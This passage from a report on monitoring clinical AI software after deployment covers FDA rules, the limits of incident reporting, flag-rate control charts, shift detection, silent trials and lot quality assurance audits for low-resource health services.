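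By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some of them may have good local results with the first version, while others may never have measured how it performs.

### What regulators require once a product is in use

After a medical device is sold, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires its manufacturer to report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. These rules also apply to software that counts as a device. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Importers and health facilities have reporting duties too. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes these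 requirements.

Much hospital software falls outside these rules. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify for this exclusion, software must not analyse medical images or signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must also support a clinician's decisions and let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician need not rely mainly on the software (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). Software that meets all the criteria is exempt from the FDA's requirements both before and after sale (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

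The exemption assumes that a clinician can catch a bad recommendation. She can if the software misapplies a guideline to facts she can see, but she is much less likely to notice that a score is low because a laboratory result never arrived, or that the model has missed a third of the ward's cases over the past year.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened its interpretation of the device rules. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Arnold & Porter says the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall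 approach. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, the leniency extends to some prediction software.

The FDA did not ask for public comment before making these changes, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. A day later, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

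In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the agency asked how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health-care providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), but neither the discussion paper nor the list of priorities imposes any duties.

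### What incident reports capture

Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's public database of incident reports for AI devices between 2010 and 2023. They linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). These counts do not show that the two products are unsafe, because their makers may report more diligently and the database does not record how often people use each product.

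The reports contain little of the information needed to investigate distribution shift. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Investigators need the location to tell whether errors cluster at one hospital, and the date to tell whether they began after a software update.

The reports can also mislead. Two recorded deaths, but in each case the death was either described as unrelated or reported with no sign that the device was involved. In another case, a heart-scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. The company reported the case as an injury and traced the error to a human analyst, not the software.

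The main problem is that shift often cannot be seen in a single patient, and filling in the forms better would not solve it. Babic and colleagues describe a model that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease she turns out not to have. The model may be working perfectly, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but no individual case proves it. Under the rules, reports describe individual events, so there is no way to report a change in the patient population or in the relation between inputs and outcome.

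Missed sepsis cases would be especially unlikely to be reported. A nurse treating a patient with sepsis sees an ordinary emergency, and she can report the software only if it occurs to her that it should have sent an alert. The Michigan researchers found the 67% miss rate by comparing every patient's scores with their diagnosis, whether or not anyone had complained. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that underreporting makes the FDA's database unsuitable for estimating how common any problem is.

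In August 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, expanded its reporting network to collect and investigate AI errors. The network may receive reports of cases that the FDA's rules leave out, but it also depends on somebody noticing an error.

### Central or local responsibility

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter if they have significantly changed a model's training data or the conditions in which it is used. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results. This would put the work on companies that know the software and when it was updated, can afford analysts, and can compare hundreds of hospitals.

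Pooling helps small hospitals in particular. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year, 40 of whom develop sepsis, and its model has a sensitivity of 60%. With 40 cases, the hospital can estimate that sensitivity only to within about 15 percentage points. A vendor with data from 100 such hospitals has 4,000 cases and can estimate the average sensitivity to within about 1.5 points.

But the average can hide a failing site, as it could in the Aravind audit. If one hospital's laboratory feed breaks and the model's sensitivity there falls to 20%, the average for all 100 hospitals drops only to 59.6%. That hospital would see that the model had caught eight of its 40 cases instead of the usual 24. Even a small hospital could recognise a drop that large, though not one from 60% to 50%.

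A vendor could look for outliers instead of averages, but it would still need accurate outcome data from every site. Babic and colleagues accept that a hospital's laboratory or patient population may change without the manufacturer's knowledge. The vendor also has a commercial interest in the result and can choose the label, as Epic did with billing codes. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites the Epic model in arguing that evaluation has to be local, because patients, data and the definition of benefit differ between places.

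Leaving hospitals to check models themselves would require those with the fewest analysts to do the most on their own. Repeated local validation has the same problem, however well it works. Nong's team therefore recommends that developers provide more information and that hospitals unable to evaluate models alone get help.

Hospitals could divide the work as the health systems did in Wong and colleagues' study. Each system analysed its own patients using a shared definition of sepsis and a shared method, and they pooled only the results. A hospital could then compare itself with others without sending patient records to the vendor. The method still needs an analyst at each hospital or in its parent system, and a parent system's combined results can hide differences between its hospitals. Emory's AUROC of 0.90 combines six academic and community hospitals, so the model could be performing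 much worse at one of them.

The FDA is now trying national monitoring of how AI devices perform in real use, under a contract that ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026. ECRI is looking for hospitals to help design the evaluation, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals buying these products to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. The contract concerns medical devices, so it may not cover decision-support software that the law exempts, in which case hospitals would still have to monitor that software themselves.

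## Checks that work with few staff and few confirmed diagnoses

A clinic can run some checks on its AI software using records it already has, and these can reveal a broken data feed within days. Learning whether the software misses more patients than it used to takes much more work, because somebody usually has to find out what was wrong with people it did not flag.

### Checking what goes into the model

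The easiest check is a weekly summary of each input, showing how many values are blank, how old the newest one is, and whether the lowest, middle and highest values are plausible. Staff can do this in a spreadsheet. The summary would have shown that heart rates had disappeared when the Boston hospital changed record systems, that Mozambique's climate feed had stopped, and that a haemoglobin of 11 in the Vietnamese registry was probably in the wrong unit.

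*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) sorts such faults into three groups. Data may be missing because a field is blank or software cannot match a person to a record in another table. Data may be out of date because a scheduled transfer failed or recent events arrive late. The same source value may also start to produce a different model input because somebody changed a code list, a unit or the software that prepares the data. To find these faults, the system has to record whether each match succeeded, how old the data were and which software version processed them.

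Staff should count missing values before the software fills them in. In the hypothetical hospital that could test only half its patients, every field held a value afterward and the median had not changed, so checking either one would not have revealed the missing tests.

Clinics should also keep a log of model versions. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the version of each release and reassessing performance whenever somebody retrains the model, changes a threshold or alters how an input is coded. A clinic that uses tuberculosis X-ray software could write down the version number every morning so that staff know when to recheck the threshold.

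The size of a data fault is a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Leest and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of operation for a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music streaming service. In week 6, a substantial share of customer profiles were missing, but restoring them would have improved the model very little. A change in the payment codes affected accuracy more.

To estimate the harm, Leest and colleagues reproduce the fault in older records whose outcomes are known, then run the model on them. In the hospital example, an analyst could delete half the blood results from hospital A's records at random and see sensitivity fall from 83% to 42%, without anyone confirming a new diagnosis. The method is promising for places with few labels, but it requires an analyst and older labelled records. Leest and colleagues tested it on real datasets with faults they had introduced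 themselves, not in a working service.

Input checks compare current data with past data, so they miss faults that have always been there, such as a feed that has lost laboratory results since it was installed. They also miss wrong values that are plausible, such as a blood pressure that a nurse copied from the previous visit.

### Control charts of flag rates

A model's outputs can be monitored without any diagnoses too. A control chart plots the number of people flagged in each period, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross:

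limits = np ± 3√(np(1 − p))

Here n is the number of people screened in the period and p is the usual share flagged. The screening programme in the first section flagged 11.6% of people. If it screens 500 people a week, it should flag about 58 of them, and the limits are about 37 and 79. The weekly count would fall outside these limits by chance about once in seven years.

A sudden jump in the share of people flagged is easy to see. In the Ho Chi Minh City comparison, the X-ray software update raised that share from 58% to 79%. Even with only 100 people a week, a jump of that size would have a more than 90% chance of crossing the upper limit in the first week.

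Smaller changes call for a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses from week to week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is this week's count, m is the usual count and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Staff investigate when S passes a set limit. If the programme's count rose from 58 to 66 a week, the simple chart would take about half a year on average to raise an alarm, while a CUSUM with k = 4 and a limit of 36 would take nine or ten weeks. A second CUSUM can track falls in the same way.

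Radiology departments have begun to use such charts. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CUSUMs that track whether each of several chest X-ray products reports a finding more or less often than expected. The charts adjust only for age and sex, so an alarm could also mean that patients were sicker. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted one site's data too late to analyse this part of the monitoring. A clinic can avoid that problem by saving its weekly counts, which take up almost no space.

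*State of the AI* describes a more elaborate system for monitoring a radiology department's own models. Technical staff get automatic daily emails about failures, and a team uses dashboards, control charts and its own code to review use, failures and data drift every week. Few clinics could staff this, but a nurse can draw a basic control chart on graph paper.

For a rare condition, a steady flag rate is very weak evidence that the model still finds cases, because most flags are false alarms. This is the main weakness of flag rates. In the screening programme, 980 of the 1,160 people flagged were well. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the number of flags per week would drop only from 58 to 55. Even if the model missed every ill person, it would still flag about 49 people a week, well within the limits.

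### Detecting shift without labels

With stored inputs and some statistical expertise, a programme can go beyond counts. One option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares an input's distribution in two periods. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of patients with a value of at most x in each period. With 10,000 patients in each period and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test flags a gap between F₁ and F₂ of about 2 percentage points or more. With 100 patients in each, the gap must reach about 19 points. A large hospital will therefore get alarms about trivial differences, while a small clinic may miss serious ones. Testing more inputs also adds false alarms. With 20 unrelated inputs, each round of testing has a 64% chance of producing at least one.

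Another option is to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose a simple way to do this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a model was wrong in 10% of labelled cases. The analyst finds the confidence level below which 10% of those cases fall. If 18% of new cases fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 18%. On standard image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method will fail if the model is confident but wrong, which may happen when software fills in a missing blood result with a normal value.

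*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, one of a family of methods that look for disagreement between models on new data. D3M aims to raise an alarm only for shifts that make the model perform worse, and its developers prove that it does so under certain assumptions. This aim is useful because, as Guan and colleagues point out, most research on shift detection does not assess the effect on performance.

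No label-free method can detect every harmful shift, because these methods use only the inputs and the model's outputs, and a pure concept shift changes neither. When such a shift occurs, the chance of an alarm equals the method's false-alarm rate, regardless of the algorithm or the number of patients.

A visible change in the inputs isn't enough to determine a model's accuracy, because the change can have several explanations. Garg and colleagues prove that accuracy can be identified only with assumptions that determine the new relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X). Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but a model that flags everyone with a fever illustrates the same point. At first, 200 of 1,000 people are ill, and the model flags 160 of them and 160 of the 800 who are well. Later, the number with a recorded fever rises from 320 to 440.

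| | Risk at each temperature unchanged (covariate shift) | More people ill, same symptoms (label shift) | Thermometer reads too high (infrastructure shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 440 | 440 | 440 |
| People who are ill | 253 | 400 | 200 |
| Ill people missed | 33 | 80 | 33 |
| Well people flagged | 220 | 120 | 273 |
| Share of people misclassified | 25% | 20% | 31% |

The last column assumes that the faulty thermometer affects people without a fever equally, whether they are ill or well. The inputs and outputs are identical in all three columns, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer for all three, and that answer can be right for at most one.

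Leest and colleagues found the same problem in their streaming data. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, in two ways. The first method reweighted old labelled records to resemble the new customers. Its average error was 0.01 when customers' behaviour had changed, but 0.16 when a fault had wiped out activity data, which was worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. The second method assumed that only the recording had changed, and its error was 0.05 for the data fault and 0.41 for the change in behaviour. An analyst who does not know the cause of a shift could easily choose the wrong method.

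### A proposal for formal testing

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to replace occasional manual reviews with statistical tests that have known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose that hospitals first test whether the data have changed. If they have, hospitals would test whether performance has dropped, and then look for the patients most affected.

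| Question | Suggested tests | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Has an input's average changed? | t-test, Welch's t-test or Mann–Whitney U | No |
| Has its spread changed? | F-test, Bartlett's or Levene's | No |
| Has its whole distribution changed? | Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Anderson–Darling | No |
| Have many inputs changed together? | Friedman–Rafsky or maximum mean discrepancy | No |
| Has the relation between inputs and outcome changed? | Tests of inputs and outcomes together | Yes |
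| Has performance dropped too far? | One-sided test of M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ | Yes |

In the last row, M₀ and M₁ are the values of a performance measure before and after deployment, and τ is the largest drop that clinicians will accept. Setting τ before seeing the results is a good idea even for a small programme, because people then have to decide beforehand how many missed cases are too many.

The order of the steps is risky where labels are scarce. A clinic that can routinely run only the label-free tests would measure performance only after one of them raised an alarm, so a pure concept shift would never lead to a performance test. The simplest performance tests also need more cases than many clinics have. Dolin and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the usual normal approximation requires at least five expected errors, which means at least 50 confirmed cases at a sensitivity of 90%.

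Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of labels is unsolved. They suggest using substitute outcomes, such as billing codes, or choosing the most informative patients to label. Their position paper reports no hospital trial and excludes language models such as the one in Nairobi. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops a test that runs continuously as data arrive. The test is designed to detect an excessive rise in errors as early as possible while controlling the false-alarm rate.

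### Silent trials and recurring local validation

A silent trial can catch faults before they affect care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys are obstructed and will need surgery. It had an AUROC of 0.90 in its original test. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020 and covered 523 kidneys in 150 patients, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

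The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was a change in image format from JPEG to PNG. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84 without age and side, and to 0.85 with them. After retraining, the model had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial.

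The model had labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, so counting its flags on the first day would have revealed the fault without any diagnoses. To measure how far the model's performance recovered, the team needed to know which kidneys required surgery, and they got this from chart review of both flagged and unflagged kidneys.

Smaller losses are more common. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than in tests on past data. One possible reason is that some data in the warehouse were not available when the models ran, as in Michigan.

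*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against the clinical truth at the site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence a major gap. They are writing guidance for silent trials, and McCradden wants them to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

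One local test is not enough if the data keep changing. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose recurring local validation. Each site would test a model on its own past records, run it silently, adjust it with the data collected, and then repeat the test regularly for as long as the model was in use. They doubt that one fixed model can suit every site, and would question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

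Youssef and colleagues argue convincingly for recurring validation, but they do not test it in a trial or specify how often to repeat it or how many cases to use. They also expect access to historical data to become normal, which is optimistic for a clinic that keeps most of its records on paper. Adjusting the model at each round creates a new version, so staff may have to reset the threshold too. For a small service, recurring validation could realistically be a small audit repeated on a fixed schedule, with the model left unchanged unless it fails the audit.

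### Lot quality assurance sampling

Health surveys already use a method for small audits called lot quality assurance sampling (LQAS). It began in factories, where inspectors took a few items from each batch and rejected the batch if too many were defective. *Performance of the Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Method Compared to Surveillance* gives the example of testing five items from a batch of 50 and rejecting the batch if even one is faulty. The sample can be small because the result is a decision to accept or reject, not a precise estimate.

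In health care, a "lot" may be a district, a clinic or a month of records. *New tools for evaluating LQAS survey designs* describes a survey in Nepal that checked whether mothers could correctly prepare oral rehydration solution, a treatment for diarrhoea. Surveyors questioned 19 mothers in each of seven areas and passed an area if at least 10 prepared it correctly. Under this rule, an area had about a 9% chance of failing if 65% of its mothers could prepare the solution correctly, and about a 9% chance of passing if only 35% could. In January 2000, five of the seven areas passed, up from three in the earlier survey.

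Field staff can apply such a rule without calculating anything. *Extending Delivery of Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention to Children Aged 5–10 Years* reports that an area in Chad counted as meeting the 80% target for a malaria prevention campaign if distributors had visited 13 of 19 household compounds. *Tracking the Quality of Care for Sick Children* (Oladele, Ormond and colleagues, 2012) explains that Nigeria's malaria programme chose LQAS for Jigawa state because it was affordable and local health workers could use it.

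The same method can test a model's sensitivity. Suppose a programme wants 90% and would find 60% unacceptable. It collects 19 people with confirmed disease, chosen without regard to the model's output, and counts how many the model missed. If the model missed five or more, the programme raises an alarm. The chance of an alarm comes from the binomial distribution:

P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(19, i) × (1 − s)ⁱ × s¹⁹⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to 4

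Here s is the true sensitivity, i is the number of missed cases, and C(19, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from 19.

| True sensitivity | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 60% | 93% |

The audit separates models at 90% from models at 60% well, but a model at 70% would pass more than a quarter of the time. *Improved assessment of mass drug administration and health district management performance* explains that areas between the upper and lower limits may be classified either way. Repeating the audit helps, because a model that stayed at 70% would pass twice in a row only about 8% of the time.

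Most of the expense is in finding the 19 cases. If 2% of people are ill, a programme that tests people at random will need about 950 reference tests on average (19 / 0.02). To be 90% sure of finding 19 cases, it should budget for about 1,240 tests. Testing only people the model flagged would cost less, but it could not reveal any cases the model missed.

Stored images make a model easier to check when an expert reading is an adequate reference standard, as it largely is for diabetic retinopathy. For tuberculosis, a second reading of the X-ray would not establish who is ill. Cases diagnosed elsewhere could help if clinics can link them to the model's earlier scores. But those cases may be more severe than the ones the programme is trying to find, and the audit would then overstate the model's performance.

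### Testing people the model did not flag

A programme that already tests everyone it flags can use those results and do its extra tests on people it did not flag. It can then distinguish the two situations in the first section, where confirmed cases fell from 180 to 120 because either sensitivity had fallen or the disease had become less common.

Suppose the programme tests a random 500 of the people it did not flag in each round of 10,000.

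| | At the start | Sensitivity falls to 60% | Prevalence falls to 1.33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People not flagged | 8,840 | 8,900 | about 8,893 |
| Ill people among them | 20 | 80 | 13 |
| Expected cases in 500 tests | 1.1 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Chance of finding three or more | 11% | 83% | 4% |

If the programme finds three or more cases, a fall in sensitivity is the much more likely explanation. This rule would still raise a false alarm in about one round in nine even if the model worked as it did at the start. With 1,000 tests and a threshold of five cases, the false-alarm rate would be about 8%, and the programme would detect the fall in sensitivity about 94% of the time.

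The tests can also give a rough estimate of sensitivity, weighted in the same way as the samples of lost HIV patients. If five of the 500 people are ill, each represents about 18 unflagged people, so the model missed about 89 cases. Its sensitivity would be 120 / (120 + 89), or 57%. But a count of five is subject to large chance variation, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 37% to 81%. An audit this small can justify an investigation, but it cannot show that one product is slightly better than another.

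### What an audit costs

Ethiopia has run audits of this kind for tuberculosis, although the readers were people rather than software. *Decentralization of Acid Fast Bacilli(AFB) External Quality Assurance Using Blind Rechecking* (Melese, Jerene and colleagues, 2016) describes how laboratories stored their sputum slides so that experts could reread a random sample. The scheme grew from four regional laboratories to 82 rechecking centres and covered 956 health facilities at its peak. Between April 2012 and June 2014, the centres reread 248,832 slides.

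Each quarter, a district tuberculosis officer visited the facility and chose slides by LQAS. A laboratory with more than 1,000 negative slides a year, where 5% to 7.5% of slides were positive, had to provide 54. An expert at another site reread them without knowing the original results. A second expert checked any disagreement, and a third settled it if necessary.

Readers received US$5 for every 20 slides in Oromia region and US$2 in Amhara. The district officer received $7.50 per facility for travel and expenses. For a laboratory with 54 slides, these payments total about $21 a quarter in Oromia and $13 in Amhara. These figures leave out the microscopes, training and supervision that came first. USAID paid for the project that set up the scheme, and it has since closed.

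In the first group of facilities, false negatives fell from 7.6% in the second quarter of 2012 to 1.6% in the first quarter of 2014, then rose to 5.2% the next quarter. Melese and colleagues call this a slight increase, but it is too large to be chance. They attribute fluctuations in the error rate to newly enrolled facilities and less experienced staff. The study had no comparison group, and laboratories also got training and better reagents, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from rechecking. The late rise is still a good reason to continue audits after a good result.

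An AI programme could copy this arrangement for stored images. At the Oromia rate, reading 950 images would cost about $240, although an eye specialist would probably charge more than a microscopist. As in the eye audits, rereading would not reveal disease the camera did not capture.

The programme must also keep the material needed for rechecking. *External quality assessment of AFB smear microscopy performances and its associated factors* covers 33 private laboratories in Addis Ababa. Nineteen of them did not store slides, so nobody could recheck their work. At the other 14, experts reread 283 slides and found seven false negatives and two false positives. Similarly, a programme that uses AI needs to save each image or input row with the score, the threshold and the software version.

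### Pooling results and acting on an alarm

Small sites may never collect 19 cases each, but they can pool the cases they have. *Evaluation of neonatal mortality data completeness and accuracy in Ghana* describes an LQAS survey of newborn death records in 20 facilities. The researchers weighted the results and combined them into regional estimates. Pooling works best for detecting a fault that all the sites share, such as a bad software update.

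Pooling cases across clinics can hide a fault at one site, as in the Aravind audit. If the model's sensitivity is 90% at nine equally large clinics and 20% at a tenth, an audit of 19 pooled cases would raise an alarm only about one time in five. A ministry could therefore pool reference tests only across clinics with the same software version and equipment, while each clinic tracks its own blanks and flag rate.

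Separate audits at many sites create the opposite problem, too many false alarms. If 100 clinics each audit 19 cases every quarter, they will get about 14 false alarms a year even if the model performs as expected everywhere. After a first alarm, it is sensible to check for data faults and then test a second sample. Requiring two failed audits cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% and still catches a fall to 60% sensitivity 87% of the time. However, it catches a fall to 70% only about half the time, and patients remain at risk during the second audit.

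Ethiopia's slide scheme made staff from the rechecking centre responsible for following up when readings disagreed. They visited the laboratory to look for the cause, such as a faulty microscope, poor reagents or a reader who needed training. If the final result differed from the original, they informed the patient's clinician. Rereading took a month and the visits another two months, which is slow for someone with untreated tuberculosis.

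A clinic cannot repair a vendor's model the way it can retrain a microscopist. Before the first audit, it needs an agreement on who can lower the threshold, return to an earlier version or switch the software off, and on how staff will screen patients in the meantime. After a failed audit, somebody should also trace and retest people the model may have missed since the last good one. Even an accurate alarm may achieve little if the clinic needs permission from a ministry, a donor and a vendor to act on it.

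### What low-resource services have tried

Some of these methods are already in use in places with few staff, though often to check people or reports rather than AI.

| Method | Use in low-resource services | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Checks on routine reports in DHIS2 and FASTR | Practical now; methods for estimating harm tested on simulated faults |
| Flag-rate monitoring | MSF tracked referrals by X-ray software in Manila | In use; formal control charts come mainly from radiology departments |
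| Label-free shift detection | Mainly proposed | Tested on benchmark datasets and in simulations |
| Silent trial | Penda ran AI Consult silently for some clinicians in Nairobi | In use, often without a full check of the diagnoses |
| LQAS | Surveys, record checks and slide rereading | A proposed extension of an established method |
| Audit including unflagged patients | Expert grading of stored eye photographs in Moga and at Aravind | In use where images are available |
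| Recurring local validation | Aravind's quarterly samples come close | Mainly proposed |

LQAS is probably the easiest of the proposed methods to introduce, because some health workers already know it. *Barriers and Facilitators to Data Use for Decision Making* describes facility teams in Ethiopia that choose a programme, such as immunisation, and compare a sample of its reported figures with the tally sheets and registers. The teams could also review a model's blanks, flag rate and latest audit at the same meeting. They would need one new register column for the model's result and a budget for testing some of the people it did not flag.
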